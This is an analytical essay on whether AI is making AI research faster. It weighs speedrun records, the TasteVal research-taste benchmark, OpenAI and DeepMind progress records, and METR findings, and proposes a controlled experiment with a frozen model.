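These records are also hard to interpret because the code for every past one is public, and a model may have read it in training. Starting an agent from the latest record stops it from copying a later one, but it may still remember a published trick that nobody has tried in the contest. Human contributors borrow tricks too, but when an agent does, its quick success reflects how much it had read and is weak evidence of how hard the idea was to find.

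Failed attempts are also unreported. The teams behind the four agents didn't disclose how much computing power they used, how many ideas they tried or how closely people directed the work. In July, METR (2026) raised the same problem about AI contributions to optimisation problems in general, and added that people mostly report successes. Without the failures, we can't measure total effort, so we can't calculate how much progress each unit of effort produced.

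Finally, the model has only 124 million parameters. Some ideas from the contest work at larger scales, since the developers of two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon. But the biggest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found hardly show up in small models, so contestants could miss them.

### A better searcher can still face the same depletion

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured effort. It tested research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, on eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The AI system being tested describes an experiment in words, and Claude Opus 4.8 always writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so that the tested system's coding skill doesn't affect the comparison.

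Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked in the same coding system and weren't allowed to use AI to choose or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard. A model that needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 counts as twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3 times, it would match an expert's 40-hour result in a little over 17 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, including salary.

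This shows that AI can search better than good researchers, at least on short tasks with a clear score. It doesn't show that the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly for AI. If Opus 5.5 stays 2.3 times as efficient as an expert however long the search lasts, that is only a level effect, and the difficulty rises as steeply for both. Evidence of a slope effect would require that multiple to grow as the search went on.

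Diminishing returns can even make the better searcher look more impressive, because they can turn a small difference in results into a large difference in measured efficiency. If an expert gets 95% of their final score in the first ten hours and spends another 30 on the last 5%, a model that takes 40 hours to reach 95% of that score is a quarter as efficient as the expert, while one that reaches 100% in the same time is equally efficient.

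Before December 2025, the efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months, and since then it has doubled every three months. Their final scores, measured relative to the expert's, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace. A doubling of the score therefore used to accompany about one doubling of efficiency, and now accompanies nearly five. The results from the eight tasks are noisy, so a moderate acceleration in scores could have gone unnoticed. Still, improvement looks much faster when measured by efficiency alone than by final scores.

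Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI progress, which raised the model's probability that better taste alone could sustain a runaway feedback loop from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. A steady series of level effects could work like a change in slope, but the trend compares successive models, each of which took a great deal of human effort and computing power to build, so it doesn't show how hard the next improvement will be to find.

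The content of the experiments is better evidence about whether ideas are running out. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. None contained a component that wasn't already in the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The best submissions mostly combined published techniques. Of the human submissions, 72% did the same, 20% used standard recipes with adjusted settings, and 8% changed an existing technique. In this setting, AI and people explored much the same ideas, but AI did so more efficiently and would presumably exhaust them sooner.

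But how soon a search stalls depends on who is searching. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved their test score after the 30th hour, compared with 43% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. Older models often ran out of improvements because they kept adjusting the settings of their first working solution rather than searching more widely. The same percentage for the human experts would be useful, but Jaffe and Sherburn don't give it.

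TasteVal also provides a problem and a way to score answers, which researchers rarely start with in real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two Claude models fell by about half, although the drop wasn't statistically significant.

AI systems have done less well on a test of choosing good problems and approaches. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the published work in broad direction but fell far short in the concrete approach. Such choices are hard to score because experts disagree about them. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, the task is to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. Both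 benchmarks also treat human choices as the right answer, so an AI would lose marks for seeing a promising direction that people had overlooked, even though an AI with that ability could escape depletion.

### Two records from inside the companies

If AI has changed how hard AI research is, the effect should appear first at the companies that use AI most. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released some evidence, but it seems to conflict.

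*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of its training. The text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record, leaving out one internal model. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. It fell by 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with 0.07 in the previous three years. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

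The change is striking, but the figure of seven depends as much on the slow years as on the fast months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved over that period mainly through later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

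gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then it fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and had spare computing power to use on the result. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the company's model from around March 2026 in similar terms, as two years of research coming together.

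On this account, human researchers found many of the ideas before 2026, but the gains from them came late. Spread evenly, the fall in loss since 2022 would be about 0.05 a year. The recent rate is about three times that, which is still fast, but a large backlog of overdue improvements could produce it for a while.

There are smaller doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI admits that the sample of text is small. Better training data could also have reduced the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data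 made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company that collected more and better code would reduce its models' loss on code, whether people or AI systems collected it.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code by October, but the company's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

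The contrast with OpenAI may come partly from what each company measured. DeepMind's index measures what its AI can do, while OpenAI's loss covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The two kinds of measure can diverge even for one company. In *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the Swedish news site Techkoll reports that two general capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers.

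A steady rate at DeepMind is also consistent with AI having contributed. In the idea production function, progress stays steady only if research effort grows fast enough to offset rising difficulty. AI may have supplied some of that growth, and progress might have slowed without it.

That could help reconcile the October report with what Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said a few weeks later. In an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may also have had newer models in mind. He gave no figures, so his remark can't outweigh the company's own measurements.

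METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from the METR report that extra AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast, even though computing power hasn't been growing any faster. If so, that counts against the strongest views about bottlenecks, which hold that more labour should achieve little without more chips. It leaves open whether a shortage of chips would slow progress later.

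The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI labour caused the speed-up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, each company sped up only once. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, which is usually attributed to the company starting to use large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Anthropic might have made the same change a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links an acceleration on three of its four measures to the arrival of reasoning models.

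Davidson points out that if progress sped up and AI labour didn't cause it, each unit of research effort must have achieved more than before. People who doubt AI's contribution should therefore become more confident that progress comes easily. In terms of the idea production function, they should raise either *a* or their estimate of *r*.

It matters a lot which of the two they raise. Reinforcement learning opened a new area to search, much as choosing the parent plants did for the sugarcane breeders in Barbados. When a new area opens, research productivity jumps, then starts to fall again as people work through it. An estimate of r based on the two good years after the jump would be too high for later years.

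### Where discovery has sped up

If AI made ideas easier to find in general, discovery should be speeding up in most fields where people use it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) gathered public records to test this and found a sharp rise in one field, some acceleration in mathematics and none in algorithms.

| Measure | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL, a data-transfer program | 9 in 2025 | 36 by late June |
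| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by early August |
| Security flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by early August |
| Playing strength of Stockfish | up about 50 Elo points a year | no change of pace |
| Best time on CIFAR-10, an image-recognition speedrun | 2.59 seconds | about 23% lower, by an AI system |

Counts of security flaws overstate how much discovery improved. Of the 15 flaws that AI found in cURL, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws across all software grew by 45% over the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to exploit grew by only 10%. Exploitation often lags discovery, so that gap could narrow. The pattern also fits the idea that AI is working through a large stock of easily found flaws that people hadn't bothered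 to look for.

METR describes the lack of acceleration in algorithms as something of a puzzle, given how often companies announce such discoveries. One possible reason is money, since companies have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws. Another is secrecy, because a laboratory has little reason to publish a better way to train models. A third is that few people may have seriously tried to improve Stockfish with AI. Its developers have credited a language model in only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. If few have tried, Stockfish's steady rate of improvement is not evidence of what AI would find.

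One of METR's records, the exponent for matrix multiplication, has since fallen sharply. By August, six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, which suggested that little progress remained. In October, OpenAI's model lowered it by about 0.12, 50 times as much. People had nearly exhausted one approach, but most of the remaining improvement was available through another. A flattening curve for human research can therefore be a poor guide to what a different approach could still find, and the other flat curves might be misleading in the same way.

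### An experiment that would separate the readings

None of this evidence isolates how quickly ideas get harder for AI systems to find. In the companies' records, the models, the computing power and the number of people all changed at once. A clean test would keep one AI system and its computing power fixed and plot its progress on one problem against the effort it had spent.

Jaffe and Sherburn varied how much one model, Claude Opus 5.0, thought between experiments. More thinking made it more efficient. Forcing it to think beyond its normal maximum raised its efficiency by 38% and its cost by 53%, which suggests mildly diminishing returns. But the 95% interval for the efficiency change runs from a loss of 14% to a gain of 118%, and the test covers only one model's choices over 40 hours. METR noted in April that nobody had publicly run agents on a contest like the speedrun with a very large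 budget, so how results there change with spending was essentially unknown.

To illustrate with invented numbers, such an experiment might find that people need 100 hours to cut a program's running time by 10%, and that each further 10% cut takes them 50% more effort than the last. It might also find that an AI system starts out ten times as efficient.

| Successive 10% cuts | Hours for people | Hours for AI, if it faces the same rising difficulty | Hours for AI, if it escapes some human limits |
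|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 3rd | 225 | 23 | 14 |
| 5th | 506 | 51 | 21 |
| 10th | 3,844 | 384 | 52 |

The last two columns start at the same value. By the tenth cut, the AI is still ten times as efficient as people if depletion explains everything, but about 74 times as efficient if the difficulty it faces rises by only 20% a step.

The AI system has to stay unchanged throughout the experiment. If its developers replaced it with a better model halfway, a series of one-time jumps could be mistaken for a gentler slope. The number of copies should also stay constant, since crowding would otherwise distort the result. The experimenters would also need to log every failure.

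The problem should also be new. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the NanoGPT records into 19 tasks in which agents try to reproduce a known improvement, with or without hints. These tasks would be convenient starting points at different stages of a field's history, but current models have probably read the answers. An unpublished problem like those in TasteVal avoids this.

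For the human side of the comparison, one team of experts could work on the problem from start to finish. Its members wouldn't get weaker on average, and they would learn each result as they produced it. If the resources they need for each advance grow as fast as the AI's, depletion is the likely cause. Other teams could work in relays, each starting by learning what the previous team did. If the relay teams need increasingly more resources than the permanent team to make the same progress, the difference measures the burden of knowledge. The experimenters would have to assign people to the teams at random, because weaker recruits in the relay teams could produce the same difference.

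Even then, a contest lasting a few months might involve too little knowledge for the burden to show. The experiment should therefore include at least two fully digital problems, one that a newcomer can understand in a day and one that takes years of study. The burden of knowledge, unlike depletion alone, implies that AI's advantage will grow much faster on the second.

A version of this experiment using the chess engine Stockfish would take fewer resources. Stockfish's developers already log every proposed change, including the failures. Erdil and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the program's efficiency cut people's progress per test by 28%. A frozen AI system could submit its own changes to the same testing process, starting from the latest version. If its progress per test fell by much less than 28% with each doubling, that would be good evidence that returns diminish more slowly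 for the AI than for people.

A large AI company could afford the full experiment. At TasteVal's prices, six attempts on each of eight tasks, each ten times as long, would cost about $135,000 for the AI if costs grew in proportion to length. The same length of work by 24 experts would cost about $2.2 million. The experiment would still cover only small-scale research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that ideas which pay off only at larger scales probably distort companies' estimates of progress very little, because companies seem to measure progress every few months. He asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. Until they do, an experimenter would have to repeat the frozen-model test with, say, ten and a hundred times the computing power, and check whether the slope stays the same.
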